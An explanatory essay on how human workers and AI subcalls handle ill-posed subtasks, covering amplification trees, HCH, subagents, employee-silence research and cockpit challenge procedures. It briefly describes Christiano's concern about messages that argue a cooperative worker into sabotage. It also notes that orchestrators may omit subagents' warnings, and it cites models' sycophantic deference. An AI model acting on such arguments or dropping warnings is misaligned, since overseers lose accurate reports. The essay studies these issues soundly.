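# Pushback, clarifying questions and escalation when a subtask is ill-posed: human workers and AI subcalls

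## What makes a subtask ill-posed, and what can whoever receives it do?

An ill-posed subtask is assigned work that nobody can do usefully as stated, because it is ambiguous, lacks information, assumes something false, contradicts itself or does not serve the larger goal. Such subtasks turn up wherever one party divides a job and another does part of it, as in offices, hospitals, armies and now software, where one AI model splits up a request and hands the parts to others. A person who receives a bad assignment can push back, which here means questioning the assignment in any way instead of carrying it out as stated. One form of pushback is escalation, which means passing the problem up to someone with more authority or context. An AI model that receives a single question, without being told where it came from, is in a different position, yet some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to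 make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed building very capable systems out of such isolated question-answerers.

### An invented city and its buses

Suppose a city runs 200 diesel buses from a single depot, and its council asks, "Should we replace our diesel buses with electric ones?" A transport official splits the question into pieces and sends each to a different analyst, but several of the pieces are faulty.

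"What does an electric bus cost?" is ambiguous because it could mean the purchase price or the cost over the vehicle's whole life. In this city electric buses cost more to buy than diesel buses but less to run, so the purchase price favours keeping diesel, while the lifetime cost favours replacing it. An analyst who chooses one meaning without saying so partly makes the council's decision for it.

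A false premise is something untrue that a question takes for granted. The question "How much did diesel maintenance costs rise after the 2021 depot fire?" has one, because there was no fire. Maintenance costs did rise that year for other reasons, so the analyst can send back an accurate figure that will make it look as if the fire happened.

"Which electric bus is cheapest per seat?" is a clear question with a correct answer, but answering it won't help. The depot needs to charge 200 buses overnight, and its grid connection can charge only about 20, whichever model is chosen.

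The official also asks how many chargers the depot should install, but doesn't give the number of electric buses or the hours they will stand idle, which are needed to answer. Another request is for a plan that replaces all 200 buses within five years and buys at most 20 a year. These requirements contradict each other, because buying 20 a year for five years provides only 100 buses.

These faults differ in how much an analyst must know to notice them. An analyst can find the contradiction by multiplying the figures in the question, but not if the official sends the deadline to one analyst and the yearly limit to another. Missing information becomes obvious as soon as someone tries to do the calculation. Ambiguity is easier to overlook, since someone who works with purchase prices all day may see only one meaning. An analyst needs a fact from outside the question to catch the false premise,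 and needs to know both the state of the depot and why anyone wants the figure to see that the question about seats is pointless.

### What the analyst can do about it

The analyst has seven possible responses, and each of them makes demands at both ends.

| Response | What the worker needs | What the person above needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer literally | Enough skill to produce something that fits the wording | Nothing at first; later, the alertness to see that the answer misses |
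| Guess and state the assumption | A plausible reading, and room to write it down | The care to read the assumption and redo the work if it is wrong |
| Ask | An awareness of the gap, and time to wait | To be reachable and to know the answer |
| Flag the defect | Grounds for thinking the task faulty | Willingness to accept a reply with no answer in it |
| Propose a better question | Some idea of what the question is for | Freedom to change the plan |
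| Stop | Permission to leave the work undone | Tolerance for delay, and a way to find out why |
| Escalate | A route to someone further up | A superior who will take the problem on |

A literal answer takes the least effort from everyone at the time it is given, while proposing a better question is among the most demanding responses because it can depend on context the recipient lacks. The useful reply to the question about seats is "find out first how many buses the depot can charge", but an analyst who has never heard of the replacement plan has no reason to write it.

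Employees often stay silent about problems they can see, even when they have the means to object. Part of the reason is the difference in rank. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a difference in experience and authority large enough to impede communication. A senior person overestimates what a junior one knows and gives an under-specified request, and the same difference then keeps the junior from questioning it. The paper also describes a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate who accepts an authority will carry out without thinking them over. The fire question falls within that zone because nothing about it looks improper.

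### Amplification trees and HCH

An amplification tree is a scheme for answering a hard question by splitting it into subquestions and giving each to a separate worker, who may split that subquestion further. A subcall is one worker's handling of one subquestion. Its parent is the call that posed the subquestion and receives the reply.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification as a way to train AI on tasks too large for any person to judge. A human expert, H, works with copies of a model, X. Given a question Q, H poses a subquestion and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes a final answer A. X then trains on the pairs of Q and A, which makes it a somewhat better assistant and so improves H's answers in the next round. H sees each reply while still working on Q, so a reply that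 exposed a bad subquestion could change the next one, although the copy of X that sent the reply has finished by then.

In their worked example, H compares two designs for a transit system by asking separately about usefulness, total cost, and risks or possible problems. In the invented city, the grid connection would come up, if at all, under risks, and the worker pricing buses would not be told about it. Christiano and colleagues can tolerate some clumsy splitting because they require only that the subanswers help H at all, however inefficiently. By that standard the question about seats is acceptable, since it only wastes a call. The question about the depot fire is harder to tolerate, because a confident figure about an imaginary event can leave H worse off than no answer would. Their experiments do not show how often this would happen, because they used five algorithmic puzzles, such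 as finding distances in a graph, and a hand-written program did all the splitting.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which Paul Christiano first posted in 2016, describes the idealised version of the tree. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without limit. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offers it as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though nobody can build it and machine-learning systems can only approximate it. In the comments, a reader called Vaniver explains that the recursion can end because Hugh answers whatever he can directly and splits only what is too complicated. Vaniver adds that a copy could also report upward that it had made no progress.

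In HCH, every worker is the same person, so no worker has cause to fear pushing back on a superior. Christiano and colleagues count the absence of incentives, politics and conflicting preferences among the advantages of their scheme over a human team. The remaining obstacle is a lack of information. A copy of Hugh knows everything Hugh knew when the process began, which may well include that the depot never burned if Hugh is a local, but it does not know what the copy above it is trying to decide.

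### Why the workers see so little and remember nothing

The research non-profit Ought planned to try such trees with real people. In Ought's 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*, each worker gets a workspace containing a question, a scratchpad and any subquestions the worker has asked, with their answers. A different person handles each workspace, for perhaps 15 minutes. Ought treats that person as a stateless map from what the workspace shows to the next action, meaning that the worker keeps no memory of earlier work and, apart from general knowledge, knows only what the workspace shows.

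The lack of memory is deliberate, because Ought wanted to record human reasoning in small steps and train models to imitate it. If workers carried thoughts from one question to the next, those thoughts would shape the answers without appearing in the record. Short slots for different people prevent this hidden state from building up. They also make follow-up conversation harder, and Ought mentions clarifying questions only as an action that another version of the system might include.

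Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a second reason. When a worker can affect the rest of the tree only through its reply to its parent, its duty is easy to state: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." This duty is wider than answering the question and, taken at face value, obliges a worker who knows there was no fire to say so. But Ought also worries that every worker may act sensibly on what it sees while the whole computation goes wrong, because nobody sees the big picture. One suggested fix is a command that gives a worker a pointer to the tree above it. A worker unsure which unit of area to report could then have a further subcall work out from that context which unit would be most useful, without asking the parent.

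Each worker sees only a small part of the material, partly because no single person could read all of it and partly for security. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers "attacks", messages that make a cooperative worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding copies of the same worker does not help, because they would all fall for the same argument. He instead proposes repeatedly breaking queries down until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack.

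He defines simplicity through probability. Suppose a person picks questions at random by a mixture of methods, and let µ(Q) be the chance that Q comes out. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so likelier questions are simpler. Half of the time the person picks a random larger question and then a random one of its N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ that could have come from many larger questions Qᵢ therefore collects probability from all of them:

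µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than its actual parent question if that parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents. With N = 16 subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32, so the subquestion has to omit about five bits of information about its parent. Informally, nobody should have a reasonable chance of guessing the larger question from the smaller one.

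Christiano's measure rewards subtasks that hide the parent question, which makes useful pushback harder. "What does an electric bus cost?" scores well because it could come from a council, a school or a journalist, and for the same reason its recipient cannot tell which cost to report. Christiano says there is no way his definition of complexity is the right one, but any replacement that rewards hiding the parent question will also encourage ambiguous questions like this one.

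Christiano would feel fairly safe if workers could receive only 10⁸ different queries, and pretty unsafe at 10³⁰. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts that range into roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. The question about the depot fire already uses 12 words without explaining what the council wants to decide. The same essay distinguishes this "low-bandwidth" worker from a "high-bandwidth" one, who may spend between 15 minutes and a day on as much of the input as time allows. The high-bandwidth worker is much more able to notice a silly assignment but, by Christiano's reasoning, much easier to corrupt. Christiano accepts that workers who see only a small part of the input lose some abilities. For example, they will translate a French sentence worse if they never see all of it. Noticing that a well-formed question is pointless seems to be another ability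 they would lose.

### Orchestrators and subagents

Many AI products now divide work much like one branch of such a tree. A model called the orchestrator divides a task and assigns the pieces to subagents, which are models that each work in a separate context. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, a subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. The orchestrator passes it a single string of text and gets back only its final message.

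This isolation is mostly meant to keep the main session uncluttered. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* warns that side tasks add noise to it, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic article that describes subagents as compressing information, with each exploring part of a question and then condensing what matters for the lead agent. An orchestrator can therefore explain a subtask's purpose at any length. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend treating the delegation prompt as a contract with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. If a present-day subagent does not know why it is pricing buses, whoever wrote the prompt left out the reason, whereas a low-bandwidth amplification tree would omit it by design.

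Subagents depart from HCH in other ways. A subagent can have tools, so one with access to the city's files could look for a record of the fire. Developers can resume a subagent where it left off, or create what Anthropic calls a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. Some subagents can send messages to other named agents in the session. An ordinary subagent therefore starts out "stateless" but need not stay that way. A warning can also reach the orchestrator but not a person, because the orchestrator may summarise the subagent's report in its own response and leave the warning out.

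A fresh context can even help with criticism. According to the UT Austin slides, a reviewer that did not choose an implementation can attack it without contradicting its own work.

It is less clear whether subagents use that freedom, and two recent accounts disagree about why they might not. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, contrasts human delegates, who share context and can recognise ambiguity, with agents that cannot tell when a task is underspecified in ways that matter. Tomašev and colleagues point instead to reluctance, since a model that tends to flatter and is biased towards following instructions may hesitate to challenge or reject a request from a person or another model. An invitation to object will achieve little if *HAIF* is right, because the subagent has noticed nothing to object to, but it might solve most of the problem if the cause is reluctance.

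Hugh's copies have no such reluctance, and they are as perceptive as Hugh. But unlike the city's analysts, they don't remember last week's assignment, have no colleague at the next desk who knows the depot, have no rough idea of what the council is trying to do, and can't go over the official's head. A subcall can raise a problem only with its parent, even when the problem is the parent's plan. Which of the seven responses can a worker still use without memory, colleagues or a view of the whole?

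## Do employees say so when an assignment makes no sense?

Unlike subcalls, the city's analysts have memory and colleagues, and they can bypass the transport official, but people with those advantages don't always use them to question a bad assignment. Researchers have studied when employees speak up or stay silent for about fifty years, mostly under the name "employee voice".

Voice means telling someone in the organisation about a problem or an idea, in the hope of improving the work, when the job does not strictly require it, and silence means withholding it. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what follows when people speak up, separates promotive voice, which suggests an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns of harm. Suggesting that the official check the grid connection before comparing buses is promotive. Pointing out that the depot never burned is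 closer to prohibitive voice. Prohibitive voice is riskier because a listener who feels criticised may not notice that the speaker means well.

### Is it safe, and will it change anything?

An employee with a concern has to judge whether raising it will cause trouble and whether it will change anything. According to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, employees tend to be pessimistic about both. The article cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

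Psychological safety concerns the first judgement. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson defined it in 1999 as a shared belief among team members that they can safely take interpersonal risks in the team. Fernández Castro (2025) explains in *Managing Culture* that, in practice, members expect no embarrassment, rejection or punishment from the others if they speak up. Speaking up can still be a waste of time in a team that is safe in this sense. If the official thanks every analyst for their comments but never changes a question, the analysts will soon have little reason to comment, even though they have nothing to fear.

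Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important with a boss. About half felt comfortable speaking up in general, 23 percent said they did not, and the rest could speak up only to some people or about some subjects.

Most people in that last group could talk about specific tasks and projects but not about wider organisational matters. An analyst like them would more readily ask the official which bus price to use than say that the replacement plan ignores the grid. But even problems with tasks were sometimes hard to mention. A man at a non-profit organisation said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything." The subject people most often felt unable to raise, named by 37.5 percent, was the competence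 or performance of a colleague or boss, and telling a boss that a question assumes an imaginary fire can seem close to criticising the boss's competence.

The interviewees gave these reasons for their silence, and most gave more than one:

| Reason | Share of the 40 who gave it |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
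| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

More people worried about being labeled or damaging relationships than about losing a job or a promotion. Milliken and her co-authors speculate that the label matters because it leads to other harms. Once colleagues think of an employee as a troublemaker, they may take even his request for clarification as an attempt to cause trouble. They may then trust him less and leave him out of discussions, which makes it harder for him to get their cooperation, and eventually his own work suffers.

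The prominence of inexperience and low rank fits later work by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, they found that feeling powerless plays a key part in why employees stay silent. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarises the studies.

The figure of 34 out of 40 counts people who had ever stayed silent, so someone who held back once in ten years counts the same as someone who holds back every week. It doesn't show how often employees stay silent. Milliken and her co-authors recruited volunteers from four part-time MBA classes by telling them that the study was about speaking up at work, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to come forward. The volunteers were also fairly young and inexperienced, and they were recalling past events. MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak their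 minds, which probably lowered the figure. The list of reasons for silence is more useful than the percentages beside it, because 25 percent of this sample is only ten people.

### Unspoken rules

Few of these people had suffered for speaking up before they stopped. Many learned to keep quiet by watching and listening to colleagues. James Detert and Amy Edmondson later used the term "implicit voice theories" for the rules that people absorb this way and take for granted. Two such rules are that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution, and that nobody should go over the boss's head.

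The rule about solutions works especially badly for ill-posed subtasks. An analyst who knows nothing about the grid may still sense that cost per seat is an odd thing to want. She has only a doubt, with no data or better question to offer, so under the rule she should keep it to herself. She may also follow the rule in her next job, under a boss who would have been glad to hear such a doubt.

### When everybody already knows

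Of the 34 people who had held something back, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt just as uneasy about raising it. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation other than shared fear. Employees may each leave it to someone else to tell the manager, just as bystanders at an accident may each leave it to someone else to call for help.

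The evidence comes from three studies described by Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school. The first surveyed 132 employees of a Fortune 500 electronics company and their managers, and found employees less willing to speak up about problems they regarded as open secrets. The other two were experiments, one with 163 undergraduates and one with 440 working adults. The effect remained in all three when the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference.

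So employees also have to make a third judgement, about whether somebody else has already pointed out the problem. If the official sends the question about the depot fire to six analysts who all know that there was no fire, each may assume that one of the other five has written back. A mistake obvious to everyone can therefore survive longer than one that only a single person has spotted. Asking one analyst by name to check the question would presumably help more than making it safer to speak up, which may not help because nobody in the office is afraid.

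### Asking what a task means

Research on employee voice is mostly about concerns and suggestions, but someone with an ambiguous assignment may simply want to know what it means. An analyst who asks an official, "Do you want the purchase price or the lifetime cost?" isn't accusing the official of anything, and the official can answer in a few words. But asking shows that the analyst doesn't know. People who ask for clarification may therefore feel that they are casting doubt on their own competence, rather than on the boss's as they would by raising a concern.

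Organisational psychologists use the term role ambiguity for a lack of clear information about what a job requires, such as which duties come first or how the boss will judge the results. It is a lasting condition of a job rather than a single incident like the question about bus prices, but it makes such incidents harder to deal with. An analyst who is unsure what her job includes may also be unsure whether she is supposed to query assignments.

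Norbert Semmer and his colleagues call a task illegitimate if it breaks norms about what someone can reasonably expect of the person doing it. Some illegitimate tasks are unreasonable because they fall outside the person's role, as when an engineer has to order the office coffee. Others are unnecessary because no one needs to do them, or no one would need to if the work were better organised.

The question about cost per seat is unnecessary in Semmer's sense, but only an analyst who knows about the grid connection would call it that. A questionnaire about illegitimate tasks therefore misses pointless assignments that look sensible to the people doing them. Research on role ambiguity and illegitimate tasks has also concentrated on stress and resentment, so it is less useful for estimating how often people send such work back.

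### Does asking make people look incompetent?

Heursen, Friess and Chugunova directly tested the fear of looking incompetent in *Reputational Concerns and Advice-Seeking at Work*. In their first experiment, which Friess describes in her dissertation, 2,521 professionals played either employees or managers. Employees answered a general-knowledge quiz and earned money for each correct answer. They could then take computerised advice, which made the questions easier without giving away the answers. A manager saw a short profile of each employee and estimated how well that person had done without advice, and the estimate determined a substantial bonus. The researchers varied whether the profile showed that the employee had sought advice.

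Employees sought advice 16 percent less often when the manager could see their choice, although the advice could have improved their scores and pay. Managers gave people much the same bonuses whether or not they had sought advice. Employees' expectations varied widely, with some predicting a large penalty for seeking advice and others a large benefit.

A second experiment brought the total to 3,469 participants, and the fear proved hard to correct. In a separate survey of 500 people, respondents often gave worry about their reputation as a reason for not seeking advice at work.

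An earlier, more encouraging finding needs more caution. According to Time, *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, a 2015 paper by Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer, suggested that people who seek advice are likely to seem more competent, at least to the people they ask. After allegations of data fraud in some of Gino's other papers, her co-authors set up a project called Many Co-Authors to record who had collected the data for each of their joint studies. Its entry for this paper lists Gino as the collector for one of the eight studies and "don't know" for the other seven. The origin of most of the data is therefore unclear, though this is not evidence of anything wrong with the paper.

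There are also hints of a real penalty. In a University of Chicago dissertation on advice-seeking, Rowsey titles one result "The Competence Cost of Taking Advice". The experiment by Heursen and colleagues is the better guide for now because it measured both the fear and the penalty in the same setting. But that setting was very different from an office. The advice came from a computer, so nobody had to interrupt a busy colleague, and the managers were strangers who saw a brief profile and had not written the quiz. An official might be less forgiving of an analyst who asks five questions in a week, each exposing a badly worded assignment.

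People worry about looking incompetent, but Anne Burmeister and a co-author found that they also hold back from asking because they fear being a burden or taking up someone's time. They were much more likely to ask when they learned that the adviser would gain something too, according to the University of Cologne. A clarifying question about an ill-posed subtask benefits the adviser in much the same way, since the official who answers it gets a figure that the council can use.

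### A trial with 544 teams

A randomised trial can show whether a firm can make people feel safer, which one-off interviews and surveys cannot. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2025) reports one at a large healthcare company. A detailed version of the paper in Silvia Castro's dissertation, *Managing Culture*, identifies the company as Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis.

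For about six weeks in autumn 2021, the firm's leaders emailed two groups of team managers, urging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings with their staff. One group received a one-page guide on finding out what each person needed and wanted in the long term. The other group's guide told managers to find out what was getting in the way of people's work, such as competing goals, projects that had lost priority or inefficient processes. A third group, the control, learned only that a study of meeting habits was going on. The main analysis covered 544 teams with 4,349 employees.

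To measure psychological safety, the researchers asked team members how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and that the team valued different perspectives. The guide on personal needs raised the score by 1.7 points, from about 83. That is a small effect, 14 percent of a standard deviation, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.2 points. The guide on work raised the score by 0.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

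These averages include many teams that had little room to improve. In the third of teams that felt least safe at the start, the guide on personal needs raised the score by 4.9 points. The guide on work worked best in the middle third, where it raised the score by 2.9 points. Fernández Castro suggests that people need a basic rapport with their manager before conversations about obstacles can make them feel safer, though she treats these comparisons as exploratory.

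Neither guide changed how much people agreed with a statement about the company as a whole: "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences." So an analyst who feels safe with the official may feel no safer going to the official's boss, which escalation often requires.

All of these outcomes are survey answers, and nobody counted how often employees questioned an assignment. The closest evidence is a separate survey at the end of the trial, with 1,524 responses. Employees whose managers had the guide on work reported more discussion of priorities and obstacles than the control group did, although their teams' average safety score had not clearly risen. A manager who asks directly what is wrong with the work may therefore hear about some of the problems without first making people feel safer.

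### What people go by when they decide

Much of what encourages or discourages an employee from speaking up lies outside the assignment. Concern for reputation, for example, can do either. The prospect of a manager watching made professionals less willing to seek advice in the quiz experiment, but it made staff more willing to give advice in some branches of a large Ugandan bank. Fernández Castro and two co-authors had half of 78 branches publicly honour their most supportive employees. Two months later, they invited staff across the bank to share expertise with colleagues. Among staff who believed their choice would stay private, 44 percent agreed in the branches with awards and 43 percent in the others. Among those who believed top management would find out, 56 percent agreed in the branches with awards and 43 percent in the others. Staff had learned from the award that management valued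 helpfulness. If management made it equally plain that it valued questions about bad assignments, employees who wanted to impress might ask more of them, although the experiment did not test this.

A continuing relationship can also either encourage or discourage employees from speaking up. One research engineer told Milliken and colleagues that he kept quiet because a particular partner gave him access to a lot of information and he did not want to lose favour. But a distant relationship with a supervisor was also a reason for silence. An analyst who has worked with the official for years has a better idea of when a blunt reply will be welcome. She can also mention a small doubt in passing and see how the official reacts before putting it in writing.

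When deciding whether to speak up, people rely heavily on what happened last time. One man said that after he offered new ideas at a meeting, senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy and unkind emails followed, so he became more careful about speaking. A woman in financial services stayed silent because someone else had already taken the same matter to the boss and got nowhere. The official's reply to one analyst's question about bus prices can therefore affect whether the rest of the office asks anything next month. Ought's stateless workers would have no such history, good or bad, to learn from.

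## Can people be trained to challenge a superior who is wrong?

When junior staff in a cockpit or an operating theatre keep quiet about a superior's mistake, people can die within minutes, so airlines, and later hospitals, have tried to train them to object. The airlines' training is called crew resource management (CRM) and emerged in the early 1980s. It teaches crew members to share information, watch one another's work and challenge mistakes, and it teaches captains to listen.

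Crew resource management (CRM) is partly a response to the authority gradient between captains and their juniors. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an accident that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed on a "steep authority gradient in the cockpit". The captain had 13,935 flight hours and his colleagues called him a "guru", while the first officer had 2,109 hours. She was still concerned during the landing and felt that she should have called again for a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away), but she did not know why she had said nothing.

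Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) argue in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* that first officers defer to captains because members of all kinds of groups defer to whoever has higher status, not because some captains are overbearing or some first officers timid. In the experiment in *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, participants, who had almost no real flying experience, deferred according to how much authority they thought the captain had, and their trust in him made no difference. Removing a few difficult captains would therefore not solve the problem. Deference is also usually sensible, since the captain generally knows more, which makes the habit hard to drop when the captain is wrong.

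### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s operated by KLM and Pan Am collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM aircraft was at the end of the runway, ready to take off, while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along it. Low cloud was blowing across the airport, and the KLM crew saw the other aircraft only seconds before hitting it.

KLM's first officer repeated the controller's instructions about the route and added, "we are now at take-off". The controller had not cleared the aircraft for take-off and did not realise it was already moving, so he said "OK" and then told the crew to stand by. At the same moment Pan Am's crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the overlapping transmissions produced a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit. The controller then asked Pan Am to report when it had cleared the runway, and its crew agreed. According to the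 Aviation Safety Network, this exchange worried KLM's flight engineer, who asked the captain, "Is he not clear then?" He repeated the question, the captain answered "Oh, yes", and the take-off continued.

*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists that emphatic answer as one of four parts of the accident's fundamental cause. The other three were that the captain took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, and did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway. The investigators also cited the weather, the radio interference, the ambiguous phrase "at take-off" and the captain's worry about exceeding his legal working hours. Their conclusions do not mention rank. The authority gradient is a plausible explanation for why the engineer, who was right, gave way after asking twice, but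 he may simply have believed the captain.

The engineer's wording made it easier for the captain to carry on. "Is he not clear then?" was a warning phrased as a question, and the captain answered it as a request for information, though he could see no more of the runway than the engineer could.

### Errors that nobody challenged

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. The NTSB counted 302 errors, 70 of which were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's mistake. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 of the 70, the uncorrected mistake had helped cause the accident.

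Crews were especially likely to leave bad decisions unchallenged. Tactical decisions, such as whether to continue a landing, accounted for 22 percent of the original errors but 40 percent of those that nobody challenged. In 20 of these 28 unchallenged decisions, the mistake was a failure to act, typically a captain continuing an approach he should have abandoned. This is harder to challenge than a wrong switch setting, because the first officer has nothing definite to point to and no obvious moment to object, and has to challenge the whole plan.

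In 11 of the 15 accidents for which this information was available, the captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that role. The NTSB had no comparable figures for uneventful flights, so these numbers do not prove that pilots who are new to each other are more dangerous.

In the study, 84 percent of the accidents involved a failure to monitor or challenge, but the NTSB could not tell whether the silent crew member had noticed the error and kept quiet or had never noticed it. HuffPost overstated this finding when it reported that 84 percent of the accidents happened because first officers were reluctant to contradict their seniors. Assertiveness training can help only when the crew member has noticed the error.

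*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at one European airline, who reported staying silent in about half of the situations in which they could have spoken up about safety. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a collection of readings on aviation, reproduces the results by rank.

| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 261 | 334 | 307 | 849 |
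| Speaking up, from 0 (never) to 100 (always) | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| *Reasons for one remembered silence:* | | | | |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Belief that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |

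First officers gave much the same reasons for staying silent as the office workers whom Milliken and her co-authors interviewed. Flight attendants mentioned punishment far more often than first officers but reported speaking up almost twice as often, so fear alone doesn't seem to determine who speaks up. The captains' high score is a poor comparison because nobody on the aircraft outranks them. All these figures depend on people's memories of their own behaviour.

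According to HuffPost, the airline had a good safety history and trained its crews well above the usual standard. *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), a later survey in the United States, found a similar problem. It asked airline pilots about their time as first officers. Two-thirds of the 822 participants had hesitated to raise a safety concern between one and ten times a year, according to a summary of the study.

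### How a warning turns into a hint

People who do speak up to a superior often soften what they say until it no longer sounds like a warning. Linguists call this mitigated speech. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied it by giving 157 American airline pilots written descriptions of eight incidents in which the other pilot was making a mistake, and asking them to write down exactly what they would say. Captains read about a first officer's mistakes and first officers read about a captain's, but the incidents were otherwise identical. In one, the pilot at the controls was flying towards a thunderstorm 25 miles ahead.

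Fischer and Orasanu sorted the requests into six kinds, here from the most to the least direct.

| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
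| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

In Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly gave hints. Greater danger made both groups more direct. Commands rose from 47 to 63 percent of captains' requests, and the three most direct kinds of request together rose from 24 to 47 percent of first officers' requests. Even in dangerous situations, though, first officers used hints more than any other kind of request. They also hinted more when a dangerous mistake was highly embarrassing for the captain, although embarrassing mistakes were usually big ones.

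A matched comparison of male and female pilots found that rank affected directness but gender did not. Among 376 pilots from three European countries, the gap in directness between captains and first officers was narrower but still present.

Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 more pilots to rate how effective each kind of sentence would be at getting them to act, and captains rated first officers' hints above first officers' commands. Both captains and first officers gave high ratings to crew obligation statements, which make clear what should happen and treat it as the whole crew's responsibility. Adding a reason also raised the ratings, without making the request seem less direct. But the researchers had defined an effective sentence as one that suited the problem and kept relations in the crew pleasant, and the captains were reading at leisure. Fischer points out that a captain may miss the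 point of an indirect remark or mistake politeness for indecision. She also notes that the experiment recorded only a pilot's first attempt, so it doesn't show what first officers do after a captain ignores a hint.

### Scripts that get blunter

Graded scripts supply the second and third attempts. Each step is harder to misunderstand than the one before, and the junior person doesn't have to invent the wording under pressure. *Speaking Up?* gives this version for a first officer:

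| Step | What the first officer says or does | What it tells the captain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm concerned about…" | There may be a problem |
| 2 | "I'm uncomfortable with…" | The first officer objects to the present course |
| 3 | "I believe the situation is unsafe." | The course has to change now |
| 4 | Takes over the aircraft if the captain does not respond | The captain no longer has the decision |

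Under the two-challenge rule, a crew member who gets no adequate answer to a challenge repeats it, and takes action if the second challenge also fails. Airlines devised the rule because a captain who fails to answer twice may be ill or unconscious. Hospitals have adopted it too, but a junior doctor can rarely take over an operation, so the last step there is usually to call someone more senior.

The scripts also change how the superior hears the objection. If everyone at the airline has learned the same three sentences, a captain who hears "unsafe" knows that the first officer is following a procedure, not just losing patience. That should make the words less insulting to the captain and less risky for the speaker.

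A script might not have been enough at Tenerife, though. The flight engineer raised his doubt twice, and the captain answered, "Oh, yes". A rule that lets the crew act only when the captain fails to respond would not have applied unless it counted reassurance without a check as a failure to respond. A crew already accelerating down a runway also has little time to work through three sentences.

### A dangerous dose

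*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966) was an early test of whether people would refuse a harmful order. An unknown "Dr. Smith" telephoned 22 hospital nurses working at night and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, a harmless, made-up drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital policy forbade nurses to accept such an order by telephone. All but one set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. About half later said they had noticed the excessive dose.

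The researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would not have given the drug. Their predictions were nearly the reverse of what nurses did when they faced it, which is a reason for caution about any study that asks pilots to write down what they would say to a captain.

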